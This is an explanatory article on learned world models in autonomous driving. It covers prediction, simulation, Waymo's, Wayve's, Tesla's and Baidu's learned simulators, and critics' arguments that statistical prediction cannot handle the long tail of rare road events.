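# Learned world models in self-driving cars, and the dispute over whether prediction is enough

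## What driving software has to predict, and what a learned world model is

A learned world model is a neural network, trained on recordings of driving, that predicts how a road scene will change, usually taking the car's own actions into account. Developers of self-driving cars use these models to train and test their software, and some designs also run one in the car to help choose its path. Some engineers expect prediction learned from enough data to provide most of the understanding of traffic that driving requires. Critics expect it to fail in rare situations, and others would rely on it only with separate safety checks.

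Suppose a car is driving down a residential street at 30 kilometres an hour, towards a parked van, when a ball rolls out from behind the van. The software has three jobs to do in the next second. Perception identifies what is there, in this case a stationary van and a small round object crossing from the right. Prediction estimates what will happen next. The ball's path is easy to predict, but it is harder to tell whether a child is about to run after it, since no sensor has detected a child. Planning then chooses a path and a speed, which might mean braking hard, or slowing gently and moving over. Any of these jobs can fail even when the others succeed. For example, a car that locates the ball perfectly may still hit the child if its forecast covers only objects already in view.

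Waymo (2020), the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, described its software as divided along these lines in a safety report. Perception classified each object and estimated its speed, heading and acceleration. Behaviour prediction then produced many possible paths for each road user, taking its type into account. A pedestrian, for example, moves more slowly than a cyclist but can change direction more suddenly. The planner used this information to choose a trajectory. In practice, the three jobs don't follow such a simple sequence, because what the driver behind will do depends on whether the car brakes. The planner therefore needs forecasts that vary with its own choice, which a world model can supply.

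For a long time engineers built the three jobs as separate modules and tuned each against its own score. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a detector can improve on its own score without helping the planner, and that a forecaster can produce futures the planner cannot use. In an end-to-end system, engineers instead train one network to turn sensor data into a planned path or controls, so that training adjusts every earlier stage to reduce errors in the final plan. Many end-to-end systems still contain lists of objects, maps of free space or safety filters.

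ALVINN, a neural network of the late 1980s, mapped road images to steering commands, and PilotNet did the same on real roads in 2016 after training on human demonstrations. Guan and colleagues trace a characteristic weakness of such networks through the later literature. A small error puts the car where human drivers seldom were, so the training data offer little guidance and the next error is larger. World models came from separate work in robotics and game-playing. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the move from networks that predicted future camera pixels from a robot's actions to networks that predicted only a compressed description of the scene, inside which researchers could train a controller. Researchers began combining the two lines of work for driving in the early 2020s.

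### Driver assistance and driverless operation

How much a wrong prediction matters depends on who is responsible for catching it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the industry's standard vocabulary, defines six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. Most of the present dispute concerns Levels 2 and 4. At Level 2, "partial driving automation", the system controls both steering and speed while a person supervises. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes the human role as "You Drive, You Monitor". At Level 4, "high driving automation", the system does all the driving within a limited service area and, in the words of NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, "you ride". A Level 4 car must also bring itself to a safe stop when something fails, without relying on a human to take over. A system's operational design domain is the set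 of roads, weather and speeds in which it is meant to drive.

The levels describe roles, and SAE International says explicitly that they do not measure performance. A driver who ignores the road with a Level 1 feature engaged is still the driver. Similarly, a Level 2 system that goes a year without a mistake remains Level 2, because its design still requires the person behind the wheel to watch for the ball and the child.

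The human supervisor is a weaker safeguard than the design assumes. In 2012 Waymo tested a Level 3 freeway system, between the two levels above, that drove itself in one lane but needed a human to take over at a moment's notice. Waymo found that its test drivers trusted the car too much and did not watch the road carefully enough to step in, and gave this as a main reason for pursuing only driverless operation. Evidence from supervised cars therefore has to be read with care, because supervisors may hide the software's mistakes and may also become less attentive when the software has a good record.

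### The definition

In its simplest form, a driving world model estimates

p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ, c)

This is the probability of each possible next observation, given all sensor readings so far, the car's actions up to and including the current one, and some context. The observations o may be camera frames or scans from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The actions a are steering and speed. The context c can include a map, a route, the weather or a text description, and t counts time steps, each a fraction of a second long.

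The formula gives a range of possible futures, each with a weight. In the van scene, a good model gives some weight to a child appearing, and more than it would on the same street with no ball. The formula also includes the car's own action, so the model should return different weights when aₜ is "brake" than when it is "hold speed". To look several seconds ahead, the software draws one next observation, adds it to the history, supplies the next action and repeats. Engineers call the result a rollout. Each step takes the previous step's errors as input, and Zeng and Dong (2026), in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, list this accumulation of error as a primary difficulty in long predictions.

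Wang and colleagues give a more general version, in which the prediction can be an observation, a set of objects, a geometric layout, or only the values that a planner needs to make a decision. *A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Wang and Yang, 2025) formally defines the car's action as an output instead of an input. Its model takes past camera and lidar frames and returns the next scene together with the car's own next movement, although the survey's description in words does mention hypothetical actions. The difference matters because a network that predicts the car's movement along with everything else may have learned only what drivers usually do and what usually follows, not what would follow if the car did something unusual.

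World models also differ in how they represent what they predict. A tokenised model replaces each small piece of a video frame with an entry from a fixed codebook, does the same for words and actions, and learns to predict the next entry in the sequence, much as a language model does with text. In *GAIA-1*, Hu, Russell and colleagues (2023) built a model of this type at the British company Wayve and used it to generate driving video controlled by text and actions. Such models can be trained with the methods developed for language models. However, a finite codebook loses some detail, and there is some evidence that this makes long predictions less stable. Zeng and Dong report that Orbis, a model that uses continuous values, stayed more stable over long predictions than models using discrete tokens.

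A diffusion model is trained to remove noise that has been added to real clips. To generate a new clip, it starts with pure noise and removes it step by step until a plausible clip remains, with the chosen conditions steering each step. Wayve's next model, described in *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025), works this way. A user can set the car's own motion, the arrangement of other road users, environmental factors and the road layout, and the model generates video from several cameras that is consistent across views, for streets in Britain, the United States and Germany. Among the image generators that Feng and colleagues tabulate, diffusion models outnumber transformer-based designs by roughly three to one. The repeated passes needed to remove the noise are practical in a data centre but harder to run in a moving car.

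A latent-state model compresses the sensor data into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts the next list from the current one and the car's action. In the van scene, the list would have to preserve the ball but could drop the colour of the van. The model doesn't have to turn its predictions back into video, so it can run very fast. Think2Drive, one of the systems that Zeng and Dong review, trained its planner on large numbers of parallel rollouts in such a latent space. The drawback is that a person can't tell by looking at the numbers that the child is missing from them.

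These categories overlap. GAIA-2 runs its diffusion process on compressed data, which makes it partly a latent model, and surveys do not agree about GAIA-1: Feng and colleagues file it under transformers, while *World Models* (2026), another survey, describes it as a video diffusion architecture. Companies use the term more loosely still. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies "world model" to the large network behind all of the company's software, which predicts other road users' behaviour but also draws maps and proposes the car's own trajectories. (The product named the Waymo World Model, a learned simulator, is something narrower.)

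### Four uses, and why skill at one does not carry over

The least visible use is pretraining. Engineers train a network to predict what happens next in large amounts of driving data, then reuse its internal features for detecting objects or planning. DriveWorld is an example. The predictions can be crude as long as the features work well for those later tasks.

A second use is simulation. The policy is the part of the software that turns sensor data into driving. It chooses an action, the world model returns the next sensor reading, and the cycle repeats, so the policy drives on a virtual road. A world model used this way is a learned simulator, and it has to respond sensibly to actions that no driver in the recordings took.

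The remaining two uses take place while the car plans. In one, the planner uses the forecast to make the plan. DriveLaW, according to Zeng and Dong, passes a video generator's internal representation straight to the planner so that the planned path and the forecast scene agree. In the other, the software generates several candidate paths and the world model scores them. WoTE does this by predicting, for each path, how the scene would look from above a moment later. To tell good paths from bad ones, the world model has to be accurate about both.

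Guan and colleagues warn against treating these roles as interchangeable. A model that produces realistic video may plan badly, one that raises planning scores may be an unfaithful simulator, and a simulator good enough for testing may be too slow to run in a car. *ReSim* (2025) reports that earlier driving world models, trained only on safe expert driving, tended to generate a safe outcome even when given a dangerous action. Such a model could forecast ordinary traffic acceptably but be nearly useless for scoring paths, because it would show the car missing the child whichever path it took. *World Models* still lists as an open question whether photorealism helps planning at all, beyond supplying extra training data.

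### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares the path the software proposes with the one a human drove in a recording. Suppose the human driver met the ball and braked twelve metres short of it. The test gives the policy the same sensor data and measures how far its proposed path lies from the human's, typically as an average distance over the next few seconds. Such tests need few resources, and anyone can repeat them on the same data. However, they penalise a path that differs from the human's but is equally safe. They also cannot show whether the policy would recover from its own mistakes, because the recording continues unchanged whatever the policy proposes.

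In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions move the car, and the next observation depends on where the car now is. That observation can come from a real road, a hand-built simulator or a learned one. The behaviour of other traffic is the difficult part. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, point out that popular simulators move other vehicles by simple rules or by replaying recorded paths. If the test car brakes in front of a replayed car, the replayed car does not slow down and drives through it. Some benchmarks are therefore only partly closed-loop, because the test car follows its own plan but other road users do not react to it.

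Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says replay is insufficient for this reason and calls large-scale closed-loop simulation critical. A closed-loop score, however, is only as reliable as the simulator's model of traffic. Replay and closed-loop tests support different claims, and experiments comparing them have found that a policy can rank well on one and poorly on the other.

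### Three meanings of "prediction alone"

Critics often say that prediction alone cannot drive a car. This objection covers at least three separate claims, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

**(a) Imitation alone: training a policy only to predict what human drivers did.** The standard method, behaviour cloning, collects N recorded situations sᵢ with the human's action aᵢ in each, and adjusts the policy π to make the average error as small as possible:

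L = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how far the policy's action lies from the human's, and the formula has no term for collisions. Comma.ai comes closest to a commercial example, though its product is driver assistance, which a human supervises. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's policy, trained on human driving data, learned to drive without any hand-coded driving rules. The training went beyond copying recordings, because it ran inside simulators, one of them a learned world model, where the policy's own actions affected what happened next. Waymo does not hold (a), because it also trains its driver by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error in simulation with rewards and penalties. Tesla's and Wayve's positions are less clear, since their best-known public statements concern the shape of the network, and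 engineers can train a network of any shape by imitation, by reinforcement or by both.

**(b) Unchecked prediction** means letting the car act on learned forecasts with no independent rules or checks. A system trained end to end can still have such checks, though the two ideas are often conflated. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of networks that go from raw sensor data to steering commands. It quotes Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai as saying that "pure end-to-end systems" did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale, and also observes that the standards Waymo recommends favor Waymo because of its head start. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that Waymo's commercial system is also trained end to end, with error signals passing back through all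 three of its large components. It differs from (b) because a separate layer tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. Waymo lists independent collision-avoidance systems as a further backup.

Wayve does not clearly hold (b) either. Its diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", though Understanding AI could find no details of how it works. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that developers cannot just add data and hope that hallucinations disappear, and that the architecture itself has to be functionally safe. Tesla comes closest to holding (b). In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, contrasts the company's approach with that of modular rivals and describes a single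 network trained as a whole from sensors to controls. That description leaves open whether other code checks the network's output. The end-to-end label does not settle the question for Waabi either.

**(c) Simulator-only approval** means judging a system safe solely on the results of a learned simulator. No company named here has publicly taken this position. Waymo rejects it, holding that no amount of simulation can replicate what its cars encounter when they drive with nobody at the wheel, and it adds human judgement and other methods of evaluation before each release. Kendall calls for a "robust behavioral safety case", a structured argument from evidence that the car behaves safely, which also requires more than a simulator score. A weaker form of (c) is harder to avoid, because a simulator may provide the only test of how a car handles some very rare events before it meets one on the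 road. Waymo uses closed-loop simulation to find and rehearse some of these events in advance.

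## The case for training self-driving cars in learned simulators

The argument for learned simulators starts from the fact that serious accidents are rare. In the United States, a crash happens about once every 535,000 miles, and only 0.064% of crashes involve hitting a tree, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International's report on the launch of GAIA-2. These figures imply roughly one collision with a tree every 840 million miles. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026. A fleet that hit trees as often as American drivers do would probably drive that far without hitting one, leaving its engineers no recording of such a crash to learn from.

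Developers can't simply stage the missing events. James (2025) points out in *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* that real hazards are unsafe to reproduce and that test tracks lack the complexity of ordinary streets. Wayve's Alex Kendall told Sequoia Capital that the hardest cases tend to be two or more unusual things happening at once. If one drive in a thousand includes a fallen traffic cone, one in a thousand includes blinding low sun, and the two are unrelated, only about one in a million includes both.

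Recording more driving is of limited help, because most of the added footage is uneventful. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese phone and car maker, calls any amount of ordinary video "insufficient" for learning the consequences of collisions and emergency manoeuvres. Road testing is also expensive. Baidu, the Chinese internet company that runs the Apollo Go robotaxis, needs more than 700,000 kilometres of road testing on average for each new version of its driving model (Lucia, *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis*, 2026).

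### What a recording leaves out

Even a recording of the right event shows only what happened after the driver's actual response. In the parked van example, the human driver braked and stopped short of the ball. Engineers now want to know what would have happened with a new policy that brakes half a second later. Once the simulated car is a few metres further forward than the real one was, the log has no images from its position. The log also doesn't show how the driver behind would have reacted to the later braking, because that driver was responding to a car that braked earlier.

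Developers can use a hand-built simulator to test any "what if" scenario within the world it models, but they first have to draw the streets and write the rules for how traffic moves. Xiaomi's team still uses such simulators to produce crashes for training, and *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* says they have good physical consistency but cover too narrow a range of traffic situations.

A learned simulator generates the missing images instead. In *HelloWorld* (2026), for example, a driving policy called Alpamayo 1.5 proposes a path, and the world model generates what the cameras would see along it, regardless of what the original car did. The simulated drive soon departs from the recorded route, so *HelloWorld* also trains the world model on its own earlier output to limit the build-up of errors.

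A simulator has to model how other drivers react as well as generate the view. *Apollo World* (2026), Baidu's report on its own simulator, describes a test in which the company's robotaxi software drove through recorded scenes twice, once with the other vehicles replaying their recorded paths and once with a learned model steering them. In ordinary scenes, 92.32% of runs ended without a collision when the vehicles replayed their paths, compared with 98.94% when the model steered them. In a second set of scenes, made up of recorded traffic conflicts, the collision-free share rose from 0% to 93.68%.

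The comparison supports the complaint about replay, because most of the replay collisions disappeared once the other cars could respond. It is weaker evidence that the responses were realistic. The pass rate of exactly zero under replay suggests that Baidu picked scenes in which replay always produced a collision, and unusually polite simulated drivers would also raise the pass rate. Baidu can set how assertive the simulated drivers are, and a policy's score depends a good deal on that setting. On a set of dense interactions, the tested car's collision rate was 2.1% with the most conservative drivers, 3.8% with the default drivers and 15.6% with the most aggressive.

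### Learning how traffic moves without writing the rules

Supporters expect the network to learn those drivers' habits and the physics of the scene from video. They argue that to predict the next second of a street scene, a network has to continue the motion of everything in it. If a cyclist disappears behind a bus, a good prediction will show the cyclist reappearing on the other side at about the right time. A network that handles occlusion badly makes larger errors, and training reduces those errors without anyone having to write a rule that hidden cyclists still exist.

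Kendall describes a world model as a form of reasoning about the physical world. Wayve put its first one on the road in 2018, a network with 100,000 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that predicted an image of 30 by 3 pixels. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that training with much larger successors leads to behaviour nobody programmed, such as edging forward at a blind turn until the car can see, or slowing in fog according to how far it can see. Both are desirable, but human drivers do them too, so a policy could also have learned them by imitation. Kendall offered no comparison with a policy trained without a world model.

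Baidu's results suggest that a model can learn roughly how traffic moves by predicting recordings, but needs additional help to avoid collisions. Its traffic model first learned to copy recorded movements, then practised on its own predictions, and finally received penalties for collisions and for crossing hard boundaries. *Apollo World* reports that the average position error over four seconds barely changed across the three stages (0.79, 0.74 and 0.78 metres), while the collision rate fell from 1.60% to 1.51% with practice and then to 0.60% with the penalties. In normal operation, the simulator also checks each predicted movement and switches to a conventional planner when a check fails, so the traffic in one of the most advanced learned simulators depends partly on rules that engineers wrote.

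A policy can practise in a simulated world that responds to its actions. Engineers choose a starting scene, add a hazard, let the policy drive, score the result and adjust the policy, then repeat with the hazard slightly earlier or the road wet. In one small example, Goff and colleagues trained Comma.ai's policy partly inside a learned world model. kashyap7x's *World Modeling for Physical AI* describes a more elaborate system called World Engine. Its developers first trained a policy by imitation, then used a learned model of traffic behaviour to create near-misses and vehicles cutting in, and improved the policy on these by reinforcement learning. A car using the resulting policy drove 200 kilometres in Shanghai without a human intervening.

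That result shows that a policy trained this way can work on real streets. It can't show much about crashes, because American drivers go thousands of times further between them. And kashyap7x, who favours the general approach, notes that the reinforcement stage made only relatively small adjustments to what the policy had already learned by imitation.

### The Waymo World Model

Waymo announced its learned simulator, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that generates photorealistic environments a user can move through. According to Waymo, most driving simulators learn only from their developer's own road recordings, so they lack the situations missing from those recordings. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos before Waymo adapted it to driving. The simulator can therefore generate events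 that a fleet of taxis would almost never record, such as a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac or an elephant in the road.

Ordinary video contains no lidar, and Waymo's cars rely on lidar as well as cameras. Waymo therefore used post-training, a further round of training, to transfer what the model had learned from flat video to three-dimensional lidar output matched to the company's own sensors. Waymo has not explained how it did this, but Baidu's *Apollo World* describes one method. It turns each lidar scan into a rectangular image whose rows are the vertical angles of the laser beams and whose columns are horizontal directions. Each cell records the distance, the strength of the reflection and whether the beam returned. A video network can then process the scan much like a camera frame and compare it with images from cameras pointing the same way. In Baidu's tests, the fast version of its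 model scored 0.333 metres on Chamfer distance, a measure of the typical gap between generated and real lidar points. Waymo gave no comparable figure.

Engineers steer the Waymo World Model in three ways:

- **Driving action.** The simulator follows the driving inputs it receives. Waymo's example is a recorded drive in which its car yielded, replayed to find out whether the car could safely have gone ahead.
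- **Scene layout.** Engineers can change the road, set the traffic lights, and place other road users or alter their behaviour.
- **Language.** A written prompt can change the weather or the time of day, or describe an entire scene from nothing.

Driving action control is the one that matters for counterfactual replay, and Waymo claims an advantage over scene reconstruction in this area. The leading reconstruction method, 3D Gaussian splatting, fits a large cloud of soft coloured blobs to the recorded images until it matches them from every camera position. Software can then render the cloud from a new position nearby. Further away, the view includes surfaces that no camera recorded, such as the far side of the parked van, and the picture breaks up. kashyap7x puts the usable range at typically only a few metres around the car, which also keeps simulated episodes short. A generative model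 can fill in the missing surfaces plausibly because it has learned what the far sides of vans generally look like.

Waymo supports the claim with side-by-side clips and no measurements. Baidu has measured a related effect. *Apollo World* reports that passing the reconstructed pictures through a generative model cut their Fréchet Inception Distance from 78.3 to 24.7 on scenes with visible flaws or inserted objects. This score compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better. The result gives some support to Waymo's argument, though it comes from a different system.

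Where data is missing, the reconstruction fails visibly, but the generator may fill the gap with something plausible but false, such as an empty pavement behind the van where a child was standing. This hardly matters for practice, since engineers want many versions of the scene anyway. It matters more when they want to know what would have happened on one particular day. Waymo seems to recognise the difference. Its model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded, and the company says this gives the "highest degree of realism and factuality" because the simulation starts from a real scene.

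Long episodes are harder to simulate because they need more computation and the picture quality becomes less stable. Waymo has a more efficient variant for these, and showed it simulating drives through a busy neighbourhood and around a stopped vehicle on a freeway. As in the rest of the announcement, the evidence is selected clips. Waymo also says that its software drives "billions of miles in virtual worlds", but not how many of those miles were in this simulator or whether training there made the cars safer.

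### How the other simulators compare

Wayve, Tesla and Baidu have each built something similar, and they differ most in what they have let outsiders see.

| Simulator | Sensor data generated | What engineers can set | Stated use | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo World Model (February 2026) | Cameras and lidar | The car's driving, road layout, signals, other road users, text | Preparing for rare events and testing against them | Announcement and clips |
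| GAIA-2 (March 2025) and GAIA-3 (December 2025) | Several cameras, up to five in GAIA-2 | In GAIA-2: speed and curvature, other road users, weather, road features, text | Training and testing; mainly evaluation for GAIA-3 | Technical paper for GAIA-2; launch claims for GAIA-3 |
| Tesla's neural simulator (October 2025) | Several cameras | Recreated and newly composed hazards | Closed-loop evaluation and long-tail tests | Talk, online post and demonstration |
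| Apollo World (November 2026) | Ten cameras and four lidars | The car's driving, other drivers' goals and assertiveness, traffic density, weather, destination | Testing and training robotaxi software | Technical report with measurements |

GAIA-2 is the best documented of Wayve's models. Its paper describes the design in enough detail for other researchers to follow, and Waymo has published less detail than that. The model has 8.4 billion parameters, and its input represents other road users as three-dimensional boxes. Russell and colleagues randomly removed parts of the box descriptions during training, so an engineer can place a cyclist without specifying which way the cyclist faces, and the model will fill in the direction. GAIA-2 can also replace part of a real clip while keeping the rest.

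GAIA-3 has 15 billion parameters and learned from about ten times as much data, according to EVMagz. Wayve (2023) recommended GAIA-1 for research, training and validation, but the company built GAIA-3 for the narrower purpose of evaluating driving systems, with safety-critical "what-if" scenarios and tests of one policy across different vehicles.

Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy presented the company's simulator at a computer vision conference in October 2025, in a talk whose recording is listed as *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025). Longport, an investor news service, says the simulator generates continuous scenes from several viewpoints and lets the AI learn the equivalent of 500 years of human driving in a day. The 500 years probably refers instead to the data that Tesla's customers produce, as EVBase's *Tesla unveils advanced AI and simulation tools to accelerate Full Self-Driving*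 reports. Five hundred years is about 4.4 million hours, or roughly what a few million cars would log if each drove for an hour or so, which fits EVBase's account better.

Apollo World can generate up to 100,000 kilometres of simulated driving a day, which Baidu equates with about three years of road testing by one car with a safety driver, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). At that rate, it would take a week to cover the 700,000 kilometres that each new driving model needs. But Apollo Go's real cars had already driven more than 390 million kilometres by October 2026, which the simulator would take over ten years to match. Being able to choose which kilometres to drive is a bigger attraction than the volume.

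Baidu also simulates whole journeys, which it calls virtual rides. The software receives a starting point and a destination and has to drive the whole way without a reset between encounters, so a clumsy lane change early on can cause trouble later. In one demonstration, the two points were a hotel and a car park near Hong Kong's airport. Baidu hopes to use such rides to prepare for cities where its cars have not yet driven.

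Baidu told reporters that Apollo World was already training its robotaxi fleet, but its technical report, *Apollo World*, describes the simulator as a foundation for "exploring the use of simulated experience for policy learning" and reports no policy that improved through training in it. Baidu's engineers also say they still lack a reliable way to score a policy inside the simulator, one that could separate the policy's mistakes from unrealistic behaviour by the simulated traffic. Baidu may well be training policies in the simulator, but it hasn't published results showing how well this works.

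Speed is another practical obstacle, because a driving policy may need millions of attempts. kashyap7x found no published runtime details for GAIA-3 or the Waymo World Model. NVIDIA has released more about its simulator, described in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), which produces 12 frames a second on a single graphics processor. Outsiders also have no agreed test for ranking these systems. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model for safety-critical use.

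### Generality from data and scale

The case for learned simulators draws on a broader belief that more data and larger networks will produce a system able to drive anywhere. Kendall, who gives the fullest version of this belief, told Sequoia Capital he was sure that Wayve's present approach, scaled up without limit, would produce a car that could drive itself everywhere. With unlimited data, he said, the network would be little more than a lookup table. Nobody can collect that much, so the network has to generalise to situations missing from its training data. Kendall thinks variety matters most for this, and Wayve uses data from many countries, vehicles and sensor arrangements. He says world models extend the data by recombining real driving rather than replacing it, so that a cone recorded in London and low sun recorded in Tokyo can appear together.

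Kendall's evidence is how quickly Wayve's software adapts to new places. When the company expanded from Britain to the United States, the software needed hundreds of hours of local data to come within 10% of the company's best performance. It then needed far less in Germany. In Tokyo, journalists were riding in a Nissan with Wayve's software four months after the company first drove there. Kendall says that safety and smoothness carried over almost unchanged between countries, while road signs and local rules needed more work. This is decent evidence that skill in ordinary traffic transfers, but weaker evidence that skill in handling rare dangers does, because few cars would have met them during the adaptation.

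The same belief explains Wayve's dislike of hand-written rules. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice-president for AI, argues that pre-programmed safety logic easily fails in situations its programmers did not foresee, whereas human drivers stay safe by becoming more cautious when they don't know what will happen next (IT之家, *伦敦自动驾驶公司Wayve成海外资本新宠儿*, 2026, a Chinese summary of a Reuters report). Kendall adds that hybrids of rules and learning often "get the worst of both worlds".

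Tesla makes a similar argument with far more cars. According to wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025), Elluswamy considers modular designs cumbersome and limiting, and would rather train a network than have countless engineers write rules. He calls the output of Tesla's fleet a "Niagara Falls of data". A fleet that large changes the argument that rare events have to be simulated. If Tesla's cars really log 4.4 million hours a day, average perhaps 30 miles an hour, and crash as often as American cars in general, they would be in some 250 crashes a day and would hit a tree about once a week. Tesla could then record events that other developers have to simulate. But its recordings would show only what happened, so Tesla, like other developers, would still need a simulator to explore what could have happened instead.

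It is less clear whether scale delivers what its supporters expect. The Decoder's *Wayve's GAIA-1 9B generates synthetic video to train autonomous vehicles* reports that GAIA-1's predictions improved as the network and its training data grew, as happens with language models. But better video prediction does not necessarily mean fewer crashes. Xiaomi's engineers are also enthusiastic about world models, but they doubt that ordinary video is enough at any scale. They added crashes from game engines and hazards from video generators, and checked the generated clips by hand.

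Kendall also endorses an industry saying that anyone with a perfect simulator would have solved self-driving, and vice versa. He cites AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go by searching through simulated continuations. But driving is harder to simulate than this comparison suggests. The rules of Go are short and exactly known, so a simulator of Go contains no errors. A learned driving simulator has to infer the rules of the road from the same kind of recordings that the policy learns from, so it may have the same blind spots as the policy.

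Tesla and Wayve have both begun carrying paying passengers, relying on this approach. Tesla put a few driverless Cybercabs into service in Austin, Texas, in September 2026, at a launch closed to the press and public, according to The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi*. Wayve had started rides in London with Uber hours earlier, which it describes as supervised (Wayve, 2026). A few driverless cars and a supervised service provide too little evidence to test the argument on the rare events that motivated it.

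## The case that statistical prediction is not enough

A learned simulator can generate rare events, such as an elephant in the road, but an engineer has to think of requesting them. In *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), Philip Koopman describes a test car that met kangaroos in Australia. Its software estimated an animal's distance by assuming that the animal's feet were on the ground, which doesn't work when the animal hops. Simulated driving without kangaroos would not have exposed this mistake, even over a billion miles.

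Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years. Two other critics have argued along similar lines for a long time. Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, is a professor at George Mason University and has been a senior safety adviser at NHTSA. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who writes about the limits of AI. None of them sets the argument out formally, but it goes roughly like this:

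1. A learned driving system responds to a scene according to how it resembles scenes in the training data.
2. When a scene differs from that data in a way that matters, the response may be badly wrong, and the system often can't tell.
3. Roads produce so many kinds of unfamiliar scene that developers can't find and train on enough of them.
4. People get through unfamiliar scenes by reasoning about them, and more data does not give software that ability.
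5. So software that relies on statistical prediction alone will keep making dangerous mistakes, too often for it to drive without human help.

Cummings puts most weight on resemblance, Marcus on the missing ability to reason, and Koopman on the sheer number of unfamiliar scenes. (Cummings and Koopman also object to using simulated data to validate a simulator, in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, but that is a separate argument.)

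### Guessing from resemblance

Cummings compares driving software to a chatbot in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. A language model predicts the next word from the text it was trained on, and a driving network predicts what an object is, and how to get around it, from labelled images. Cummings argues that neither understands the situation or can judge whether its predictions are good enough to act on. Her example is a June 2022 crash involving a car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The car began a left turn, predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn too, and stopped in the middle of the junction. The Prius, which was going too fast to turn, hit it.

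In lecture slides, Cummings (2024) ranks tasks in four levels, from skill through rules and knowledge to expertise. Neural networks work bottom-up, by finding patterns in data, but the higher levels require top-down reasoning.

Some gaps in the data are easier to close than others. In late 2024, Cummings told Krietzberg, the host of a technology podcast, about a man juggling in the middle of a San Francisco junction. The training data probably contained no jugglers, but engineers know that jugglers exist and can add pictures of them. The problem would be harder if the juggler used flashing balls, because vision networks struggle with rotating lights, such as those on a fire engine, which look slightly different from one moment to the next. Cummings says researchers don't know how to fix this. Instead, she suggests that the car detect the fire engine by some other means, such as a radio tag,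 and pull over until the engine has gone.

Cummings's crash research fits the argument less well. Cummings (2025), in *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, sorts California crashes from 2022 and 2023 into categories that include perception, planning and unexpected actions by others. She told Krietzberg that most of the problems were in perception. A car that fails to see something has failed to recognise a pattern, and better sensors or more data might fix that without any new ability to reason.

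In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings adds that neural networks are "nondeterministic by design", because a language model gives different answers to the same question. But a trained network does fixed arithmetic and returns the same output for the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences. Chatbots vary because their software picks at random among likely words, and engineers can turn off this randomness. A car, however, never receives exactly the same input twice, and as Cummings wrote in IEEE Spectrum, it can behave very differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because of the sun's angle.

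### Cases without end

Marcus was making this case by 2016, in an interview he reprinted in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* in 2023. He said self-driving cars were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto, but they were "just memorizing things", so their performance depended on how closely the world matched the training set. He gave the example of a parade, where a driver who has seen few parades can still notice the crowd, stop and wait, but a network might not recognise the crowd because it doesn't look like the individual pedestrians it has learned.

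By 2023 he had another example, a robotaxi that had got stuck in concrete. "No matter how much data these things are trained on, there's always something new," he wrote. That is surely true, but it would take figures to show that new things come up often enough to make the car dangerous.

### The heavy tail in numbers

Koopman calls anything under-represented in the training data an edge case, even if it looks ordinary to a person. His 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a pedestrian with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross, and then drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it round. The elements of both scenes are familiar, and only their combination is new. Twenty features that can each be present or absent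 give about a million combinations. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues more generally that each rare problem is different in kind, so patching one doesn't fix the others.

A distribution has a heavy tail, in Koopman's sense, when its rare events are so numerous that together they make up a large part of the risk. Suppose that ten hazards each cause 1% of a car's failures, and that another 10,000 each cause 0.001%. Engineers who fix all ten of the common hazards remove 10% of the failures, but fixing a hundred of the rare ones removes only 0.1%.

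| | Ten common hazards | 10,000 rare hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all failures caused by the group | 10% | 10% |
| Failures before a given hazard turns up, on average | 100 | 100,000 |
| Share of all failures removed by the fixes | 10% (after only ten fixes) | 0.1% |

The two groups are equally dangerous at the start. After a hundred fixes, the rare group is still causing 9.9% of the original failures.

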